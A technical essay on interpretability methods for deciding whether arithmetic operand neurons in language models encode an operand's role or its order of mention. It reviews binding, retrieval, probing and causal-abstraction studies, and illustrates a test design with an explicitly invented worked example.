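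The researchers also took the heads' outputs from sentences with longer openings, keeping the distance between the two mentions of the subject constant. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57, so the signal doesn't depend on position counted from the start of the sentence. It could still encode either order of mention or distance, because swapping "Mary" and "John" in the first clause changes which name comes first and also moves the first "John" two tokens further from the second.

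### Binding IDs and the order of pairs

In other tasks, a model has to remember which things belong together. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model prompts that began "Alice lives in the capital city of France", continued with a matching sentence about Bob and Thailand, and asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model adds a *binding ID* to each person and each country:

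$$z_{\text{person}} = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad z_{\text{country}} = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

Here $f_E(e)$ represents the person, $f_A(a)$ the country, and $k$ the pair they belong to. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with the same $k$ as Bob.

They estimated the difference between the two IDs by averaging over many prompts, then added it to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's. Accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.00 for the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 for the second, as expected if the model now matched each person with the other's country. Swapping the IDs of both the people and the countries restored accuracy to 0.97 and 0.99. Using random vectors instead of the estimated difference had almost no effect.

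Feng and Steinhardt then altered the rotary position information so that the two people exchanged token positions while their vectors stayed the same. The answers barely changed. The same intervention on the countries had a small effect, mostly a general preference for later countries. Token position therefore does not link a person to a country. But the first pair in the text always has the first ID, so a binding ID could simply record order of mention.

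Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, gave Llama2-7B prompts that list seven objects in seven boxes, starting "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and then ask about one box. They took the vectors of the queried boxes from a middle layer and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Along one direction, the boxes lined up in order of mention. When they moved Box Z's vector along it in steps, the model's answer changed from coffee to stone, then to map, and on towards the end of the list, with a few repeats and skips.

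They ran three controls that would also suit arithmetic:

- **Filler at the front.** This moves every box without changing the order. A box's value on the direction correlated strongly with its order and almost not at all with the length of the filler.
- **Equal token positions.** Repeating a dummy statement put boxes with different places in the order at the same token position. They still lined up by order.
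- **No relation.** Some prompts mentioned the same objects and boxes but said only that they were scattered around. The values of the objects on the direction still correlated strongly with those of the boxes mentioned alongside them, only slightly less than when the text said what was in each box.

The third result is the most relevant to neuron labels. The correlation holds even when nothing is in any box, and Dai and colleagues conclude that the direction mainly encodes order of mention. Calling it a "containment" direction would therefore be misleading, even though it affects which object the model assigns to a box.

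The order in which a text introduces relations can also serve as a label that stays with each relation. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) used texts that state several facts about each person, such as "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm". A linear projection of each city's vector in layer 15 of Llama3-8B-Instruct recovered two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation (birthplace or residence, for example). Both numbers follow the order in which the text introduces people and relations.

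They then shuffled the facts about each person after the first, so a relation introduced first could come last in a later sentence. A projection fitted to the shuffled texts still predicted the indices in the original texts with an $R^2$ of about 0.8, and the reverse also worked. Each relation apparently keeps its index across sentences instead of getting a new one in each, which is closer to a role. However, the people stayed in the same order, so part of the good fit may come from the person index. They also didn't trace the representation to individual heads or neurons.

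### Retrieval by order and by content

When a prompt contains only two or three pairs, order of mention is enough to find the right one. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tests nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 groups, using pairs of prompts for which different retrieval methods give different answers.

In a short example, the original prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second prompt says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers patched the final token's vector from the second prompt into the original, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer.

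| Information in the patched vector | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|
| The queried group is second in the list | jam |
| The question is about Ann | ale |
| The answer is the token "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | tea |

They call the first three *positional*, *lexical* and *reflexive* retrieval. "Positional" here refers to a group's order of mention in the list, not its token position. Reflexive retrieval uses a pointer to the answer token itself. This helps when the answer comes before the queried word, as in "Who loves tea?", because the causal mask prevents the earlier token "Tim" from receiving information about the tea.

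In gemma-2-2b-it with 20 groups, order of mention controlled the answer near the beginning and end of the list but explained only about 20% of answers in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a formula combining all three kinds of retrieval, and its predicted distributions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that always chose the item at the indicated place scored 0.44, slightly worse than one that treated every item as equally likely.

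This comparison understates the effect of order. Many of the unexplained answers were close to the indicated place, so the model represented order imprecisely. A formula that used order alone but allowed for this imprecision scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which word in the group the question asked for.

A two-number subtraction has no middle, so order should work about as well there as it ever does. An order neuron in "226 - 68 =" would therefore be unsurprising, and the same model might rely more on content in a longer expression. The mixture changed little when sentences between the groups made the prompts ten times as long, but at 10,000 tokens of filler, the order information had nearly disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. A shifted-position test needs only about 25 tokens, well below that amount.

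Word order and lexical content also occupy different parts of the space in which an attention head compares queries with keys. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) found that order usually takes up two or three dimensions of that space and content nine or ten. Decomposing an operand head's queries and keys in a similar way could show which of the two determines where the head attends.

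### Agent and patient in four constructions

The closest sentence equivalent of the subtraction design is in *A Bag of Concepts* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026). The study crossed two roles, agent (who acts) and patient (whom the action affects), with first and second position in four constructions: active and passive sentences, clefts, relative clauses and datives. With three pairs of nouns, such as doctor and nurse, this gave 600 families of four sentences for each of three models.

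After each sentence, the prompt asks who performed the action, and the score is the log-odds of one noun against the other. Here is one family, with positive scores favouring the doctor:

| Sentence | Doctor's role | Doctor's position | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | agent | first | 8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | agent | second | 8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | patient | first | -1.00 |
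| The lawyer treated the doctor. | patient | second | -2.38 |

Any such set of four scores has the form

$$\ell(r, p) = \mu + \rho\, r + \pi\, p + \kappa\, r p,$$

where $r$ is 1 for agent and -1 for patient, and $p$ is 1 for first and -1 for second. Each role occurs once in each position. Averaging over position therefore adds $\pi$ once and subtracts it once, and does the same with $\kappa$, which leaves $\mu + \rho\, r$. The doctor's average is 8.56 as agent and -1.69 as patient, a role effect of 10.25. The order effect, $2\pi$, is 0.88. The interaction, $2\kappa$, is -0.50, and it compares active sentences with passive ones, just as the interaction in the subtraction design compares the two formats.

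Averaging removes the order effect from the comparison, but the order effect may still be large. The same procedure would classify a neuron with an order effect of 10 and a role effect of 1 as a weak role neuron. For neurons, it is safer to report both effects.

Dawlah and colleagues also trained linear probes to recover the noun's role from the full residual stream at the end of the sentence. On sentences with the same pair of nouns, accuracy was 0.989 in Qwen3.6-27B, 0.975 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.978 in Gemma-3-27B-IT. A probe that used only position would score 0.50, because the agent comes first in exactly half the sentences.

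The probes did much worse on new nouns. When trained on two pairs and tested on the third, they had an accuracy between 0.594 and 0.644 at the noun's own token. At the end of the sentence, accuracy was 0.283 in all three models, well below chance. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to the probing setup. There is thus good evidence that the final vector distinguishes "the doctor treated the nurse" from the reverse, but little evidence that it contains an agent direction that works for any noun.

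A role neuron in arithmetic doesn't need such a general direction. If it responds to minuends between 200 and 250, it combines a role with particular numbers. We can test it by checking whether its response to 226 depends on the number's role, just as the sentence families keep "the doctor" and change its role.

### Role schemes

Work on *tensor product representations* gives a precise way to state the confound. The idea is that a vector can encode a structure as a set of *fillers*, the items in it, each paired with a *role*, its place in the structure. Roles in this sense include plain positions such as "first". Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give the example of the sequence 2, 1, 7:

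$$f_2 \otimes r_{\text{1st}} + f_1 \otimes r_{\text{2nd}} + f_7 \otimes r_{\text{3rd}}.$$

The tensor product $\otimes$ multiplies every coordinate of the filler vector by every coordinate of the role vector. Without the role vectors, the sum would be the same for 7, 1, 2 in any order. One can recover the item in place $j$ by multiplying the sum by a vector $u_j$ that has a dot product of 1 with role $j$ and 0 with the other roles.

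A *role scheme* is a choice of which roles the items in an input can fill. For "226 - 68 =", the roles could be first and second, or minuend and subtrahend. As a toy example, let each number's filler vector have one coordinate, the number itself, and let the two role vectors in either scheme be (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Prompt | First and second | Minuend and subtrahend |
|---|---|---|
| 226 - 68 = | (226, 68) | (226, 68) |
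| subtract 68 from 226 = | (68, 226) | (226, 68) |

On standard-format prompts, the two schemes differ only in the names of the role vectors, so only results on prompts like the second can be evidence for one scheme over the other.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with sentences in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They fitted tensor product representations to the vectors that seven language models produce at the full stop, then tested each fit by giving the fitted vector to a decoder trained to reconstruct sentences from the models' real vectors. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the roles subject, verb and object gave perfect accuracy. But the subject was always the second word, and they note that a scheme based on word position would capture essentially the same information.

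They then used sentences with varied syntax, including passives and subordinate clauses. A scheme based on each word's position from both ends of the sentence did substantially better than one based on syntactic roles. The perfect fit on simple sentences therefore wasn't evidence that the models encode subjects and objects as such. The test may somewhat favour word order, because the decoder must reproduce the sentence word for word. Zhang and McCoy fitted subject, verb and object roles to another fixed template and explained over 60% of the variance in three language models, but that fit could also reflect word position instead of role.

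Roles based on structure did better when the task required the model to use structure. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20b six tasks and replaced the model's vectors for the input with fitted ones at every layer. Task-specific roles gave the best results on all six. One task was arithmetic of the forms a * b + c and a + b * c, where the first number is a factor in the first form and an addend in the second. Accuracy on this task was within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

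They could also edit a number's role by subtracting its contribution in one role and adding its contribution in another. Exchanging two numbers this way produced the expected answer 97.8% of the time. In a fixed expression, however, such an exchange changes both order and role, as when "226 - 68 =" becomes "68 - 226 =". The sentence tasks separate order from role better. When GPT-OSS had to make sentences passive or change their tense, edits that followed sentence structure worked well, while edits that followed only linear order mostly failed.

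Changing a word's role usually required edits at many tokens. Editing only the word's own vectors was almost as effective as editing more tokens for changing which word was present, but much less effective for changing its role. Information about an operand's role could likewise be spread over several tokens, so failing to find it at "226" would not show that the model lacks it.

### From names to numbers

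The experimental designs transfer to arithmetic more readily than the conclusions do. The S-inhibition experiment, for instance, suggests a test for any component that influences where an operand head attends. A researcher can patch in that component's output from a prompt where the minuend has a new value but the same position, and then from a prompt where it has the same value but a new position. If only the second patch redirects the head, the component passes on the minuend's position.

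The S-inhibition heads correspond to an earlier stage of processing than operand neurons, though. Their pointer directs where other heads attend before those heads copy a name, whereas operand neurons respond to numbers that attention has already moved to the final token. A position signal could therefore control the query of L16H21, the main first-operand head in Llama3-8B, and affect neurons' heatmaps only through the number that the head selects.

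Moving from directions to neurons is also less simple than it sounds. Suppose the stream at the final token contains an order direction $b_o$ and a role direction $b_r$, with strengths $o$ and $r$. A neuron with input weights $w$ then receives

$$w \cdot h = o\,(w \cdot b_o) + r\,(w \cdot b_r) + \text{other terms}.$$

A probe can find both directions regardless of $w$. Some neurons may read one direction or a mixture of the two, and many may read neither. The high accuracy for agents and patients shows that role information can be read linearly from the stream, but it doesn't identify a neuron that reads it. *Interpretability in the Wild* doesn't identify one either, because it analyses attention heads and leaves the MLPs, which contain the neurons, for later work.

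The binding tasks also differ from subtraction in that order distinguishes one pair, such as Ann and ale in "Ann loves ale", from the next, and the two members of a pair are of different types. "226 - 68 =" has only one pair, and both members are numbers. Binding IDs show that models can keep pairs apart by order, but they reveal little about how a model tells apart two numbers in the same relation. The agent and patient sentences and indirect object identification are better evidence for that, because the two nouns or names can fill either role.

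Finally, the heads in GPT-2 small can pass on ready-made position vectors, but rotary models such as Llama 3 and GPT-OSS don't have these vectors. McCoy and colleagues could still edit place information in GPT-OSS's residual stream, so a rotary model can evidently build this information itself. Only recordings from Llama's operand neurons can show whether they read it.

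## Deciding what a neuron encodes from the combined tests

Running all three tests on the same neuron is enough to decide what it encodes in most cases, though no single test is conclusive. In the third test below, the researcher moves the main operand head's attention to the other operand without changing the head's values or output weights.

| Filler before or after the expression | Reversed order | Head redirected to the other operand | Conclusion |
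|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its operand | Follows the same role | Responds to the other operand | Role neuron, with selectivity taken from a head that selects by role |
| Keeps its operand | Follows the same role | No response | Role neuron; the head may not be the only source of its selectivity |
| Keeps its operand | Follows the same place in the order | Responds to the other operand | Order neuron, with selectivity taken from a head that selects by order |
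| Keeps its operand | Follows the same place in the order | No response | Order neuron; the head may not be the only source of its selectivity |
| Switches to the number now at the old position | Any result | Responds to the other operand | Follows the number at a fixed position, with selectivity taken from a head |
| Same change for every pair of operands | No operand pattern | No response | Positional neuron |
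| Keeps its operand | Large role and order effects | Any result | Mixed |
| Keeps its operand | Inactive for every pair | Any result | Undecided |
| Loses its operand without switching | Any result | Any result | Undecided |

The filler test should come first, because if a neuron is tied to a token position, its response to reversed prompts depends on where the numbers fall.

### One neuron, step by step

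This example assumes that the neuron that is active in the standard format when the first number is between 200 and 250 is in layer 20 of Llama3-8B. Both operands have reached the final token by then. Layer 20 might be too early in GPT-NeoX-20B, where Baeumel and colleagues could decode the first operand of a subtraction at layer 26.3 on average and the second at 19.6. The results below are invented.

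Adding 25 filler tokens before the expression leaves the same stripes in the neuron's heatmap, at 80% of their original strength. Adding two tokens after the expression doesn't change the heatmap. The neuron still responds to the same operand, so it tracks either the operand's role or its order in the expression.

In the reversed format, its selectivity index is 0.70 for the minuend and 0.15 for the subtrahend, compared with 0.86 and 0.07 in the standard format. The stripes still cover minuends from 200 to 250. Let $d$ be the minuend's index minus the subtrahend's, so that $d_{\text{std}} = 0.79$ and $d_{\text{rev}} = 0.55$. Then

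$$\text{role part} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{\text{std}} + d_{\text{rev}}) = 0.67, \qquad \text{order part} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{\text{std}} - d_{\text{rev}}) = 0.12.$$

The neuron mostly follows the operand's role. It is also active on "226 - 294 =", where the larger number is outside its range, so it isn't following the larger number.

Finally, the neuron is inactive on "subtract 226 from 294 =", as a role neuron should be. When the researcher moves L16H21's attention from 294 to 226, the neuron becomes active. These results put the neuron in the first row of the table. It is a role neuron in these two formats, but only because L16H21 selects the minuend in both.

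### Swapping activations between formats

These tests establish what the neuron responds to and how, but not whether the rest of the model uses its activation as information about the minuend. The strongest single test is an *interchange intervention* across formats, because it tests both at once by patching activations and checking a specific prediction about the new answer.

Suppose the base prompt is "226 - 68 =" and the source prompt is "subtract 191 from 285 =". The researcher records the activations of a group of first-operand neurons at the equals sign in the source run, inserts them into the base run and runs the later layers. The model should answer 285 - 68 = 217 if the group encodes the minuend, or 191 - 68 = 123 if it encodes the first-mentioned number.

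| Base prompt | Source prompt | Role | Order | Larger number | Group encodes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 226 - 68 = | subtract 191 from 285 = | 217 | 123 | 217 | 94 |
| 226 - 68 = | subtract 285 from 191 = | 123 | 217 | 217 | -94 |
| subtract 68 from 226 = | 191 - 85 = | 123 | 35 | 123 | 106 |
| 226 - 68 = | 285 - 191 = | 217 | 217 | 217 | 94 |

If the patch has no effect, the answer stays at 158 in every row. Together, the first two rows distinguish between role, order and the larger number. The last row is a control within one format. It can show that the group carries an operand, but it can't distinguish between the three operand hypotheses because they all predict the same answer there.

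The cross-format transfer by Naganna and colleagues comes close to this test. They used donor runs with the same operands and mismatched donors with different operands, but they scored how often the target's correct answer appeared. The test requires counting how often each predicted wrong answer appears, and it also requires donors that mention the operands in the opposite order.

The model should be able to solve both prompts, which is harder to ensure for subtraction than for addition. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* reports that Qwen3-8B gets almost 100% of additions right but about 57% of subtractions, while OLMo-2-32B gets over 99% of additions right but about 56% of subtractions. An instruction-tuned model would be a better choice for the second row, whose source prompt has a negative answer.

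### The causal abstraction behind the test

The predictions in the table come from two small models of how subtraction might work. In the role model, the variables are the minuend $M$ and the subtrahend $S$, and the answer is $M - S$. In the order model, the variables are the first number $X_1$, the second number $X_2$ and the format. The answer is $X_1 - X_2$ in the standard format and $X_2 - X_1$ in the reversed one. Both models always give the right answer, so we can't use accuracy to determine which one the network uses.

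Causal abstraction is a way of comparing such a model with a network's internals. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition as

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the small model and $i$ is an intervention on the network. The map $\omega$ translates that intervention into one on the small model, and $\tau$ translates the network's state into values of the small model's variables. Changing the neurons and then reading off the result should give the same answer as changing $M$ and recalculating.

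An interchange intervention uses values from a real input because, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) explains, that input and the small model together determine what the inserted state should mean. An arbitrary activation has no such meaning. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines the usual score, *interchange intervention accuracy*, as the proportion of interventions after which the network and the small model give the same output.

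$M$ always equals $X_1$ in the standard format, so the role and order models must get the same score there, and only cross-format pairs can distinguish them.

The score also depends on how freely the researcher can choose the translation between neurons and variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complex. Copying activations of a fixed group of neurons avoids this problem because there is no translation to fit.

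It may be too strict, though. Geiger and colleagues describe networks trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation ("same" or "different"). No set of neurons in a hidden layer matched the intermediate steps of the obvious algorithm, but directions found by rotating the layer's vector space did. If interchanging neurons fails, the model may still represent the minuend in directions that many neurons share. A researcher could then fit a rotation on some templates and test it on others, but a positive result would apply to those directions, not to any individual neuron.

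### Why the test needs groups of neurons

A neuron tuned to 200-250 can't represent 285, so inserting its activation can't produce 217. A test of that neuron alone needs simpler predictions. With "226 - 68 =" as the base and "subtract 226 from 294 =" as the source, the role hypothesis predicts that the inserted activation will be near zero and will lower the logit of 158, while the order hypothesis predicts no change. With "subtract 91 from 226 =" as the source, the predictions are reversed.

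A single neuron's effect may still be too small to measure. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that each heuristic raises the correct answer's logit only slightly, and even removing all the neurons of one heuristic left most answers correct. In Pythia-6.9B, it took about 25 well-chosen neurons per layer to bring accuracy close to zero. Naganna and colleagues had to copy about 50 per layer, or about 800 across 16 layers, to repair most failures. Averaging over hundreds of prompt pairs may reveal a single neuron's effect on the logits, but probably not a change of answer.

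The groups should come from the decision table, with role neurons in one and order neurons in another. If a researcher patches all first-operand neurons together, the mixture could produce 217 on some prompts and 123 on others, or no clear answer on any. The groups should also exclude neurons that respond to the result, because those would carry the source's answer into the base run.

Later neurons can still read the original 226 directly from L16H21's output, which competes with the inserted signal. A fair measure therefore compares the rise in the logits of 217 and 123 with the effect of a random, equal-sized group of neurons from the same layers.

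### Is position just how the model implements role?

Someone could object that nothing here is confounded, because in symbolic subtraction the minuend is the number before the minus sign. A head that fetches the first number is therefore fetching the minuend, and the model uses position to implement role. On this view, position and role are two descriptions of the same thing, so it makes no sense to ask which one the neuron tracks.

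"Minuend neuron for prompts of the form a - b =" is a sound label even if the neuron's response depends entirely on a head that selects operands by order. Under Geiger and colleagues' account, a network implements a variable if its parts have the right causes and effects, and a positional mechanism can have them.

The comparison with heat fails outside that format, because the prompt "subtract 68 from 226" separates the minuend from the first number, whereas no one can change a gas's temperature while keeping its molecular motion the same. A claim that the neuron encodes the minuend *in general* covers that prompt too, so standard-format data can't support the claim. Restricting the claim to one format doesn't favour the role label over the order label either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that when some explanation fits exactly, dropping queries can only enlarge the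 set of explanations that fit exactly. Both labels fit within the standard format, so a careful paper would report both.

The objection is more interesting if an order neuron signals 68 on "subtract 68 from 226 =". Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for a component to represent something: it carries the information, the system uses the information, and the component can misrepresent it. If the model answers -158, the later layers may be treating 68 as the minuend, and one could say that the neuron represents the minuend but does so incorrectly here. If the model answers 158, this defence is much weaker, because the later layers must be ignoring the neuron, outweighing it, or using it differently in this format.

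A neuron's label may also depend on the operation. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues compared the top 100 neurons for addition and subtraction in each layer and found an average overlap of 19% for the units digit, 9.2% for tens and 19.8% for hundreds. A first-operand label from addition is therefore weak evidence about a neuron's role in subtraction, even when the word order stays the same.

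### Screening thousands of neurons

Nikankin and colleagues' ranking leaves 3,200 neurons for each operator. If none of them responded more to role than to order, about 160 would still pass a test at the 5% level by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a neuroscience example of the same problem, in which a brain scan analysis done without correcting for multiple comparisons found that a dead salmon's brain activity predicted the emotions in photographs.

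The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/3,200, or 1 in 64,000. A handful of templates isn't enough to reach it. Independent evidence about word order comes from new templates rather than more operand pairs, because a model run without randomness gives the same activations every time. Suppose $d$ is measured in $T$ templates, half of which mention the minuend first. If the neuron has no preference for role, $d$ should be as likely to be positive as negative in each template, so the smallest possible p-value is $1/2^T$. With six templates that is 1 in 64, and it takes 16 to get below 1 in 64,000. Methods that control the proportion of false discoveries are less strict when many neurons pass.

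The templates used to select neurons should differ from those used to test them. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) criticises the common practice of ranking neurons with a probe and then judging the ranking with the same probe, which confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. Selecting operand neurons raises a similar problem. If a researcher picks the neurons with the clearest stripes on "226 - 68 =", those neurons will probably look less selective on any other template, and this could easily be mistaken for an effect of word order. Naganna and colleagues used 100 prompts to find neurons and another 100 to test them, which guards against picking neurons that look selective only on the first set of prompts, but not against picking neurons that look selective only on one template. A better design would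 select neurons on one pair of templates and measure both word orders on new ones.

Shuffling labels shows how much agreement to expect by chance. When Naganna and colleagues shuffled the heuristic families among neurons, the average overlap between formats for multiplication in Llama-3-8B was still 0.568, compared with 0.757 for the real labels. The difference is significant ($p < 10^{-4}$), but chance alone would produce most of the raw agreement.

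The test above flips the labels "minuend" and "subtrahend" within whole templates, which keeps the heatmaps intact. Shuffling the operand values instead would make the test too easy. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, found that every smooth quantity easily passes such a test because shuffling destroys the smoothness. Neurons tuned to number ranges would pass easily for the same reason.

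The trained network can also be compared with one that has random weights. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, predicted a review's sentiment far better than guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of 100 randomly initialised copies. For operand neurons, this comparison would show whether training produced the selectivity, but not whether a trained neuron follows role or order.

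Even a tiny role effect can be statistically significant with enough templates, so a study should report the role and order parts for every neuron, preferably as a scatter plot. For example, a neuron with a role part of 0.40 and an order part of 0.35 is much better described as "mixed" than as a role neuron, the label it would get if each neuron were classified by its larger part. The study should also give $d$ for each format, so that readers can spot neurons that are selective only in the standard format.

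### Do learned features avoid the problem?

Some of the difficulty may come from analyzing individual neurons, since one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) instead replaces the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a *transcoder*, a network that approximates their outputs using many learned features, only a few of which are active at once.

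For addition, they drew an *operand plot* for each feature, showing the feature's activity at the equals sign on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99. This is the same kind of heatmap that Nikankin and colleagues made for neurons, and it has the same confound, so a clean stripe shows only that a feature is specific to one operand in this template.

A companion paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread sorts the features into three main kinds: "add" features respond to one operand, "lookup table" features to a combination of both, and "sum" features to the result. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", one lookup feature responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Suppressing the feature for the 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the units place. Suppressing the feature for the 9 gave 91 rather than the expected 92.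 The researchers warn against reading too much into such numbers.

The companion paper also explains why lookup features are necessary. If a feature's input is a sum of one term for each operand, $u(a,b) = g_1(a) + g_2(b)$, then

$$u(x,y) + u(z,w) = u(x,w) + u(z,y).$$

A feature that is active on $(x,y)$ and $(z,w)$ must therefore be active on at least one of $(x,w)$ and $(z,y)$. A feature for "the sum is 5" can't arise in one step, because a feature active on 1+4 and 2+3 would also be active on 1+3 or 2+4.

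The lookup feature responds to 6 and 9 in either order. If it read the two operands directly, it would also have to respond to at least one of 6+6 and 9+9. If it responds to neither, an earlier step must already have combined the operands, and the feature can't get its selectivity from a single operand head.

Lindsey and colleagues also looked for text other than "a+b=" prompts that activates this feature. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period began at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted an end at minute 45. It was also active in a table of costs that rose by a constant amount, and in citations of the journal *Polymer*. In the citations, the model seems to add the volume number, 36, to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, to get 1995. Replacing the feature with one for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction to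 1998. In "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4 + 5 contributed to an intermediate result instead of the final answer.

The citation is the best evidence against a purely positional account of this feature. The year 1959 isn't in the text, so the model must have recalled it, and it has no token position or place in the order of mention. Few neuron studies have tested anything this far from their original template.

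Addition has no minuend, and a feature that accepts its operands in either order shows no preference between them that needs explaining. It is still unclear whether the "add" features, the closest equivalent of operand neurons, encode an operand's role. A subtraction feature specific to the minuend would test this better than any number of new contexts for addition.

The method also leaves out the step that matters most for operand heads. It can trace a number from "36" to the equals sign, but it can't explain why a head attended to "36" because it holds attention patterns fixed. In the companion paper's example, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends on "Aunt". The analysis shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that attention selected "Sally" because it followed "Aunt". A later post in the Transformer Circuits Thread adds a way to attribute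 attention to the features behind queries and keys. Applying it to "a-b=" and "subtract b from a=" could show whether the features that direct an operand head encode role or order.
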